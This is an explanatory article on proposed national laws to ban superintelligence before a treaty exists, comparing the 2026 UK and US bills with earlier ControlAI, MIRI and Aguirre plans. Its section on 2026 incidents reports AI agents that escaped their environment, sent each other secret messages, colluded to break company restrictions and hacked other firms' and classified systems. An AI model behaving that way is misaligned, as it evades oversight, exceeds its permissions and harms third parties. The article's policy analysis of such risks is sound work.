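# National laws to halt superintelligence before a treaty exists

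## What a national first phase is

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people who want governments to prevent its development have published plans in which individual countries pass laws first and a treaty follows. The national first phase of such a plan consists of the bans, licences and reporting duties that a country adopts on its own before any international agreement exists. In September 2026 legislators brought forward two bills of this kind, one in the British Parliament and one in the US Congress.

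The case for a halt starts from the fact that developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Training is an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical settings until the system performs well. Nobody can confidently tell from those numbers why the system acts as it does or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that developers are not on track to solve this problem before they build a superintelligence, and that a system with the wrong goals could then permanently disempower humanity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that favours a halt, and many researchers are less worried. In a 2023 survey that the paper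 cites, most respondents at leading AI conferences gave less than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, but 38% gave at least a 10% chance.

### Frontier training, compute and the research loop

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, and compute refers to those chips and the processing capacity they provide. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or data centre works.

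Legislators can regulate either the total computation used in a training run or the speed of a data centre. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes both. Developers would need a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and data centres would need one to operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A data centre running at exactly 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would take a little over three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. A developer who wanted to finish the same run in a month would need nearly forty times that speed, and could hardly avoid the data-centre rule except by splitting the work among dozens of smaller sites.

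A compute threshold is a limit on the compute used to train a model, and proposals differ widely on where to set it. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed to forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues chose the same level two years later. Anthony Aguirre's plan *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives an example limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. The lower limit would have made it illegal, while the higher limit is about 250 times the compute it used. Choosing a threshold is hard partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. Better algorithms also let developers get more out of the same compute, so a fixed threshold permits steadily more capable systems.

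Planners use compute because officials can find and count it more easily than any other part of AI development. The chips are expensive and physical, and few factories can make them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) calls compute the main point at which a government could intervene, but says the government might also have to restrict research on algorithms.

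Algorithms matter all the more because AI can work on them. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. As long as people do most of the research, the supply of skilled people limits its pace. Once AI systems can do it, each generation may shorten the wait for the next, and Scher and colleagues think this loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They therefore want a halt to take effect before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive domains, if it could automate AI research. A law that forbids only superintelligence might apply too late, when the system that builds the superintelligence is already running. Several proposals therefore also restrict precursors, the capabilities or resources that lead towards superintelligence.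 Automated AI research is the precursor they restrict most often.

### Why planners put national law first

A treaty to halt superintelligence would have to bind states that distrust each other, above all the United States and China. Each would want proof that the other was not running a secret project, so negotiators would need to settle who may inspect whose data centres before either side gave anything up. A national legislature can act without these negotiations, and a president or prime minister who already holds the necessary powers can act even sooner.

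Miotti based a timetable on this difference in speed. One major country, such as the United States or the United Kingdom, would immediately cap the compute that anyone may use to train an AI system. It would also set up a register of large training runs and a way to shut them down in an emergency. It would then draft a treaty and present it at a summit six months after the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Most of the major AI powers would sign within twelve months of the British summit. Those twelve months passed with no cap and no treaty. This is weak evidence about whether national laws or treaties are slower, since no major country took even the first step, but it does suggest that a national ban may not come quickly. Domestic opponents can still block a ban that needs no other country's consent.

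Countries also have a legal reason to start with national law. A treaty binds governments, but private companies do much of the frontier training, so a government that signs must then make rules that bind its companies. Miotti's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), commits each state party to regulate AI development above a lower compute threshold and stop it above a higher one, and leaves implementation to the state. A country that already has a regulator, a licensing system and an official record of its large data centres could comply almost as soon as it signed.

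This second argument shows that national law is necessary, but not that it must come before a treaty, since governments often sign a treaty and legislate afterwards. The case for legislating *first* has to rest on the time saved and on an expectation about how other countries will respond. In ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, individual nations lead by adopting the measures domestically, and then build enough consensus and pressure for a treaty. Whether other countries would respond that way is an open question.

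### The phases of A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI, is the plan that most clearly separates the national step from the international one. Its stated purpose is to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years and to use that time to reach a stable international arrangement. It has three phases, numbered from zero.

Phase 0, which they call Safety, consists of institutions, laws and policies that countries should put in place immediately. The measures serve four conditions:

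- no AI systems that improve other AI systems;
- no AI systems that can break out of the environment in which their operators run them;
- no "unbounded" systems, meaning systems for which nobody can give a sound argument that they will not use dangerous capabilities;
- a limit on general intelligence, so that no system reaches a superhuman level.

Licences tied to compute thresholds support these conditions. Governments could then catch a dangerous project either by what the system can do or by how much compute went into it.

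Phase 1, Stability, is the international part. Its institutions are meant to keep the Phase 0 measures from collapsing through a race between rival states or a secret breakaway by a government or private group. Phase 2, Flourishing, is a research programme at the end of this long postponement. With the danger contained, scientists would develop ways to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people could eventually have very powerful AI and keep control of it.

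The objections began early. By 6 October 2024, the blogger starship006 (2024) had written in *Note 1* that the safety conditions were fairly costly and that the measures needed to meet them were likely to be unpopular. The blogger also thanked the planners for trying.

Miotti and colleagues expect the Phase 0 measures, properly carried out, to stop *anyone* from developing superintelligence for 20 years. But Phase 0 consists largely of national laws, which mostly bind people and companies within one country's reach. The 20-year figure makes sense only if every country able to host a serious project adopts the measures, or if an international agreement soon covers those that do not. ControlAI concedes in *The Direct Institutional Plan* that countries must ultimately agree to enforce international rules. So for part of Phase 0, one country will have acted unilaterally, binding its own developers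 while other countries have not bound theirs. Most of the disagreement about national bans is over who would then catch up, what the first country would lose, and whether its example would bring the treaty closer.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* deals with that period by making the national halt reversible. In its example, the US executive branch asks companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Oversight and licensing follow within about a year. Meanwhile, the United States presses other countries that host AI development to take similar steps, and tells them that it may lift its own pause if they refuse. A law can do the same through a reciprocity clause, which makes a national duty start, continue or tighten only if other countries accept a comparable one. The clause keeps the first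 country to act from halting alone for long, but it also means that a single determined hold-out could end the whole halt.

### From the 2024 plan to the 2026 bills

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) on 22 October 2025 (date from Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories of the one-sentence Statement call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. A note beside the text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

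The same institute had circulated a letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month halt to AI training, which Silicon Valley did not heed, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). The later demand went much further, setting two conditions for lifting the ban but no end date. It still drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including those of five Nobel laureates and of political figures from the left and the right. Such broad support was easier to get because the demand leaves out who should impose the ban. People who want Congress to act immediately could sign it alongside people who would accept only a worldwide treaty.

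Legislators took up the demand eleven months later. On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, announced legislation for a permanent ban. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the text of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

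Both bills combine a domestic ban with a commitment to seek an international one, so both are first phases in the sense used here. Sobel's is a private members' bill, and such bills very rarely become law without government support, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judges that the American bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

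### Four views of acting first

Views on such laws fall roughly into four groups. ControlAI and the sponsors of the two bills would ban superintelligence at home first, then work towards a treaty.

Others would halt only if other countries do. Scher and colleagues, who have drafted an agreement for the United States and China to lead, argue that a halt must cover all countries to be effective. Appeals to international bodies also come from outside research institutes. On the day Sanders and Casar published their text, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

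A more moderate position is to regulate frontier AI without a ban. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed that developers of the most advanced systems disclose essentially everything about a system to a federal evaluation programme before deploying it. This camp overlaps with the others. MIRI, for example, wants a full halt, but its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* warmly welcomes the bill on the ground that a government has to know what developers are building before it can decide what to do about it.

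The remaining camp opposes national restraint altogether. Its most powerful member in September 2026 was President Donald Trump. Cappelletti reported that Trump had resisted calls for more government oversight, even from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three of the companies it would bind.

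## The case for banning superintelligence at home first

People who want to ban superintelligence at home first think that a country that built it would not control it, and so would win nothing. President Trump took the opposite view in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that humans control even today's most lethal weapons, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives and could overpower any government's security forces. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a position paper for ControlAI, support unilateral national bans because a system capable of staging a coup endangers the government of the country that hosts it. On this view, a government has reason to ban superintelligence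 for its own protection, even if no other country has agreed to do the same.

The case for acting first depends heavily on the premise that nobody could control a superintelligence. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off armed whatever the other does, so a country that disarms alone loses. That reasoning fails if the weapon would harm the country that built it. A government that thought its own developers had a fair chance of keeping control might prefer to race, particularly if it expected a rival to build the system anyway.

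Miotti argues that no technical solution is in sight because AI capabilities are growing much faster than research into controlling them. Miotti also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has said people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside AI models. Even if one scientist found a solution, no law would stop another company from going ahead without it. The lack of a solution supports a ban now, but it is a weaker reason for the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose.

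A home ban should also make the call for a treaty more credible. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes it as a superintelligence research company before anything else. If an American president asked China to give up superintelligence while OpenAI advertised that aim, he or she would be asking China to do something the United States had not done. Casar has faced the objection, partly from the technology industry, that a compulsory domestic pause should wait for an international agreement. He replied, according to Roll Call, that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the worry about China.

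### The time in which a ban can work

Miotti also argues that governments can enforce a ban only for a limited time. The industry is easy to monitor now. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and most of the designs come from the American firm NVIDIA. The largest data centres draw as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to map the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates between 2024 and 2025. But algorithms are improving and chips may get smaller, and Miotti thinks the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years.

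Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI employee, that OpenAI's GPT-2 may have cost around $43,000 to train and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost has fallen nearly 600-fold in about seven years, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. If the cost of frontier training fell at the same rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $10 million in five years. It may well not, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and engineers have had years to work out how to reproduce it cheaply.

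Still, dangerous systems will almost certainly become easier to train, which is a reason to act soon but also makes a ban harder to sustain. Once a small group can train such a system on modest hardware, counting data centres will not catch it, and the state will need much more intrusive policing. Aguirre concedes in *Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *How to not build AGI* that limits on compute will get harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and values them mainly as a way to gain time. The chip supply chain also gives some countries more leverage than others. The United States has a good deal of power over the chip trade, while a British statute would control none of the three companies on which Miotti's argument relies.

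### The incidents of 2026

The sponsors of the American bill say that developers are already losing control. The announcement from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also describes an incident that came to light in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it.

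Miotti's main example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from wide release in April because it could carry out cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency said it broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The Trump administration responded with voluntary reviews of new models and export controls. Miotti thinks these measures treat AI as a very good cyberweapon and miss the larger danger of a system that nobody directs. In September, after the incidents that Sanders and Casar cite, Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

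None of these systems was a superintelligence, and a supporter of licences or compulsory testing could cite all the same incidents. They are stronger evidence against relying on voluntary promises than for a ban. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if a technology became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic had said it would pause scaling or delay releases if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. Sanders and Casar say that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises, and present their bill as a way to make them do so.

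Some of the companies' own staff have similar fears. A researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team backed the American bill, saying "we shouldn’t be playing such games", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Two months later, on 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

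Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and Anthropic conceded that this would not make a model safe. If a regulator examines models only before public release, a company can avoid the examination by never releasing its most dangerous model. Both bills ban *development*, which also covers models that a company keeps for internal use.

### What the two bills would do

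Sobel's bill is based on ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May 2026, though the version before Parliament may differ in detail. The draft defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the British state and puts the Home Secretary in charge. It would be an offence to work intentionally to develop such a system or to recklessly disregard the risk of developing one. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence.

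The draft also restricts precursors, some more severely than others. It requires only monitoring for compute. The Home Secretary designates the main providers and publishes a register of them, and each provider records who uses its chips, how much they use and, as far as it knows, for what. The draft requires precautions for four skills of AI systems: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding such behaviour in training. Automated AI research, where AI does much of the work without a person approving each main stage, would be a crime in itself.

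Inspectors could enter business premises, demand records and test AI systems. They could also bar the developer from watching a test or keeping its contents, which would make it harder to train a system to pass. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity on a reasonable belief that someone was breaking the law and adding to the risk of superintelligence. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could stop work for up to six months at a time, even if nobody had broken a rule.

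Individuals who develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence would face up to life imprisonment. Companies would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and further daily fines if they continued. The court would order the model destroyed, and normally the hardware and data behind it too. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research. An employee who took part would also be guilty unless they could show that they did not intend to, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The fine for ignoring the precautions needs redrafting because it refers to clause 13(7), while the offence is in clause 13(9).

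The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public release.

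A separate provision bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of six precursor traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The traits include the capacity to automate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to deceive humans. The ban also covers deployment inside a company, and the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations.

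Sanders and Casar's bill would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty", according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Under the corporate penalty, a company would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business, the news site MeriTalk explains. For a large developer this is much worse than the British fine, since a company can survive losing a tenth of a year's turnover.

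The table sets the two bills beside the two earlier plans. *A Narrow Path* is a policy plan and contains no statutory text.

| | *A Narrow Path*, Phase 0 | *Keep the Future Human* | UK bill (ControlAI's draft) | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Aims to prevent it for 20 years by limiting general intelligence | Indirect, through caps of 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Yes, with no end date | Yes, permanent |
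| Precursor ban | AI that improves AI, AI that can break out, unbounded systems | Advises forbidding AI built to escape, deceive or improve itself | Automated AI research; compulsory precautions for four skills | Any system with one of six traits |
| Licence or approval | Licences tied to compute thresholds | Licences in tiers, by capability | None | Pause first, then charters, plans and approval before release |
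| Compute register | Compute thresholds, applied through licences | Developers report compute for models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Register of main providers, who record their customers | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Inspection | No statutory text | Independent audits; chips could report their own use | Entry to premises, records, testing of systems | Department monitors frontier systems at all stages |
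| Penalties | No statutory text | Strict liability, in some cases personal and criminal; court orders to stop | Up to life in prison; fines of £18 million or 10% of turnover | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies |
| Duty to negotiate | Left to Phase 1 | Agreement between the US, China and others | Home Secretary must seek a treaty and convene ministers twice a year | Department must pursue agreements with the State Department |

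The most surprising gap in the British draft is that it requires no licence, because licensing is central to ControlAI's other proposals. A developer could start a run of any size without permission, provided it took the precautions and avoided the banned research. The Home Office would learn of the run from the compute providers or an inspection, and would then have to find grounds to stop it. A licence would make the developer show beforehand that the run was safe. But licensing needs a regulator with staff and standards, whereas the draft would take effect three months after becoming law.

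Sanders and Casar avoid that delay by stopping advanced development while the regulator gets ready. Their pause would last until a condition is met, with no fixed end date. If a president who disliked the law understaffed the new department, the pause would legally continue, hurting the companies the president meant to help. But the president could also decline to prosecute anyone who broke the law.

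Aguirre relies more on liability. Developers of systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre thinks legislators could clarify liability faster than they could build a regulator, and hopes that companies would then not develop full AGI until they could make it safe. But fines and lawsuits can't deter a developer from risking a disaster that would leave nobody alive to enforce them, which is presumably why Aguirre adds hard caps. Aguirre also places prohibitions mainly at the international level, because developers can avoid a local ban by moving.

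### Superintelligence and data centres

ControlAI opposes some unilateral restrictions on AI. On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to pause AI development through a moratorium on data centres (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Leahy and Alfour oppose any American ban on new data centres.

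Leahy and Alfour expect that restricting the precursors to superintelligence in one country would fail to stop its development. Companies could develop better algorithms, run them in existing data centres, or build new data centres in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. They also think the restrictions would weaken the United States. Armies use AI on the battlefield, biologists and mathematicians use it in research, and companies use it for most software development. A country that gave up precursors on its own would lose these benefits while hoping that China did the same. Leahy and Alfour would therefore restrict precursors through agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

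The distinction makes sense because a country loses nothing useful by giving up superintelligence if nobody can control it, but does lose something by giving up computing power, which is useful either way. But only their second objection separates the two bans, because a company that can move its data centres to the Emirates can move its superintelligence project there too. The British draft would not cover the project after such a move, since it applies only to activities of which a substantial part takes place in the United Kingdom.

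The distinction is harder to keep in law, because a workable ban must also restrict some precursors. ControlAI's own draft bans automated AI research in Britain whether or not any other country follows. It also makes developers limit their systems' skill at cyberattacks, which Leahy and Alfour, pointing to Mythos, list among the strategic benefits of precursors. The draft binds the Crown, including the armed forces and the intelligence services, and has no exemption for defence research. By the standard that Leahy and Alfour apply to the United States, these restrictions are a unilateral sacrifice.

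ControlAI could defend the draft by arguing that precursors differ. A data centre can serve hospitals and banks as well as AI developers, and the draft only monitors it. Automated AI research leads much more directly to superintelligence and has fewer other uses. This is a reasonable place to draw a line, but it replaces the position paper's simple rule that banning *any* precursor alone would hurt the country. ControlAI would instead have to judge how dangerous and how useful each precursor is. It could also say that a ban would hurt Britain less than the United States because Britain has less frontier development to lose, but a British ban would be less effective for the same reason.

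The second defence does not apply to the American bill, whose restrictions on precursors are also much broader. Sanders and Casar have said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. The bill lists both traits, so Reason concludes that it would outlaw systems that frontier developers already make. If that reading is right, the United States would give up useful technology from the first day, and the claim that a country loses nothing by banning superintelligence alone would not apply to most of what the bill forbids.

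## The case for halting only if other countries do

Many people who want to slow AI down, including the heads of several AI companies, would not accept a binding halt in one country alone. They argue that a country that stops while others continue gives up its lead and is no safer, because someone else can still build a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the closest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

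This argument combines two points that lead to different conclusions. If the danger remains when only one country halts, that halt is not enough, but it could still be worth having while diplomats negotiate an agreement. Losing the lead is a reason to wait for other countries only for someone who thinks the lead is worth having. Scher and colleagues, who think developers are not on track to control a superintelligence, accept that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead. Executives who hope to control a superintelligence have more reason to care who builds it first.

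### The companies' condition

In Roll Call's report, Casar names no one when he describes resistance in the technology industry to a compulsory domestic pause. But several executives have said publicly that they would support a pause if other countries paused too. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, which is the bill behind the data-centre moratorium that Sanders announced in March, cites two of them in its findings. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. Amodei would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. The bill cites both men as evidence that industry leaders want pauses, but its moratorium does not include their condition.

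Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, gives the fullest version of the companies' position. Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic concedes that this is hard, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. It could pause alone immediately, but it thinks this would mostly change which company leads.

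In the same month, OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) similarly called, in *Built for broad benefit*, for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). The statement describes each company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

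The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later. Their statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. In ABC News' account, *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), neither Altman nor Amodei asked for a halt when they addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei asked governments to agree on common testing standards and to keep AI from building biological weapons.

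The companies' argument is weaker against a national law than against a voluntary pause. If Anthropic stops alone, OpenAI and Google carry on. An American statute would stop all three, and the main remaining rivals would be the Chinese companies, which Scher and colleagues estimate are about six months behind. A company can also sometimes pause by itself. In July an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a pause to deal with a security breach is much easier to justify to investors than an indefinite one.

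Companies might also agree to a pause among themselves. In a September letter, the lawmakers behind three American state laws on frontier AI urged the labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (New York State Assembly, 2026). But Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Even companies that all want to pause may therefore need government permission.

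In September 2026, a country that would halt only if the United States and China both did was in practice not going to halt. At the Security Council meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected both a pause and new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming technological blocs and urged countries to promote open-source models. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, which would fall far short of a halt.

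### National bans as treaty duties

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids training above a compute threshold and restricts research towards superintelligence. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could admit others. Members would locate their AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. The researchers expect most other states to join because of the two leaders' influence. Members could offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, or impose sanctions on them, and could disrupt a dangerous project if nothing else worked.

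Article I of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders. Article IV also bars each party from letting anyone in its jurisdiction conduct training runs above the threshold. Under this plan, a state would use a national ban to keep a promise it had already exchanged with others. The draft would share power among countries through a council of 15 that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Only parties would have the right to operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a country that stayed outside would lose that right as well as goodwill.

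These duties fall on parties, so they bind nobody until the treaty enters into force. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed but not yet ratified must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but it need not carry out the treaty's terms. For the meantime, Scher and colleagues set out immediate steps for different actors, and a staged version that builds up gradually to the full agreement. The book's treaty draft advises against smaller steps that only keep open the option of shutting AI research down later, on the ground that the situation is already out of hand.

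The companion draft's timetable makes some early legislation hard to avoid. Each party would have 120 days from entry into force to find, list and consolidate every large cluster of AI chips in its territory. Its officials would need legal power to make owners report and move their chips, and a legislature that began work only when the treaty took effect would probably miss the deadline. Someone who wants to wait for other countries before banning anything therefore still has reason to support a national compute register and inspection powers now.

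### What the bills make conditional

A legislature can also put a reciprocity clause in its own statute. The ban could start only when named countries have passed theirs, lapse if they do nothing by a deadline, or tighten in steps as others join. The law could also penalise countries that refuse to legislate, for example by cutting off their supply of chips.

S. 4214 would require the Secretary of Commerce, from the day it became law, to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI training or deployment, to any country without laws "comparable" to those listed in the bill. This would partly address the worry that American companies would respond to a moratorium by shipping their chips to the Emirates.

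But the list has little to do with halting AI. It requires government approval of AI products before release, policies that prevent job losses and share the wealth from AI, and rules that new data centres receive no subsidies, create union jobs and do not raise electricity bills. A country that met all these conditions would pass the test even if it kept training ever larger models, while one that outlawed superintelligence might fail because it subsidised its data centres. The United States would fail its own test at first, because Congress would still have to enact the laws the bill describes.

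The bill also has no procedure for deciding whether a foreign law is comparable. The Secretary would presumably decide with wide discretion, since few foreign laws will match every item on such a long list. The condition also doesn't apply to the American moratorium on building data centres, which would end when Congress passed the listed laws and expressly lifted it, whatever other countries had done by then. The bill would therefore not assure Hassabis and Amodei that anyone else had stopped.

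The ban in ControlAI's British draft does not depend on other countries halting. Under clause 40, it would take effect three months after Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval of an act. Clauses 32 to 35 require the Home Secretary to seek an agreement that prohibits superintelligence worldwide and includes inspection and ways to induce outsiders to join. The Home Secretary must also engage with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Home Secretary may decide whether to approach China, which is odd in a law meant to produce a worldwide ban.

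Some of these duties are demanding. Within six months of Royal Assent, the government would need plans for several emergencies, including a project abroad that seemed likely to produce a superintelligence, and would then have to rehearse them every six months. It would also have to report to Parliament each year on the steps it had taken towards a treaty, and state its negotiating objectives in the first report. Yet a Home Secretary could hold every meeting and publish every report without getting any closer to an agreement, and the ban would continue until Parliament repealed it.

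### Two conditional pledges

The European Union once made a climate pledge that would tighten if other countries acted. In 2007 its leaders committed it to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to cut 30% if other developed countries accepted comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU beat the 20% target but never adopted the 30% one. As in S. 4214, much depended on the word "comparable", and the EU itself judged whether others had done enough. But because the 20% target was unconditional, the EU still had a real commitment when other countries did not match its offer.

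The National Popular Vote compact, an agreement among American states, uses delayed commencement. Each member promises to give its votes in the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the president, to the candidate who wins the most votes nationwide. No member has to do so until states with a majority of the electoral votes, 270 of 538, have enacted the compact in "substantially the same form". A state that joins early therefore gives up nothing until enough others have joined.

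Maryland was the first state to join the compact, in 2007. By the spring of 2024 the members had 209 electoral votes, and the compact had still not taken effect. A 17-year wait is frustrating for a voting reform, but it would probably make a halt to superintelligence useless, since the people who want a halt expect the danger much sooner. Compliance with the compact would also be easier to check than compliance with any arrangement between the United States and China. Its members can easily read each other's laws, and votes in the Electoral College are public, whereas a training run can be kept secret.

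### A sample trigger clause

A simple American clause might read as follows:

> The prohibition on frontier training comes into force when the Secretary of Commerce certifies that China has a comparable prohibition in force. It lapses if the Secretary certifies that China no longer has one.

Suppose that China passes the same clause with the names reversed. The American ban would then wait for the Chinese ban to be in force, and the Chinese ban would wait for the American one. Neither would ever start, even though both countries had passed laws to halt. The remedy, as in the compact, is to count enactments and start both bans on the same day. A better clause might be:

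> (1) The prohibitions on frontier training and automated AI research take effect 60 days after the United States and China have both enacted them in substantially the same form. (2) The ban on superintelligence, the compute register and the powers of inspection take effect immediately, whatever any other country does. (3) An independent panel reports every 90 days on whether China is enforcing the prohibitions. It may use satellite images, records of chip sales, intelligence and any inspections China permits. (4) If the panel finds a forbidden project in China, and China does not stop it within 60 days of notice, the prohibitions in clause (1) lapse unless Congress passes a law to keep them.

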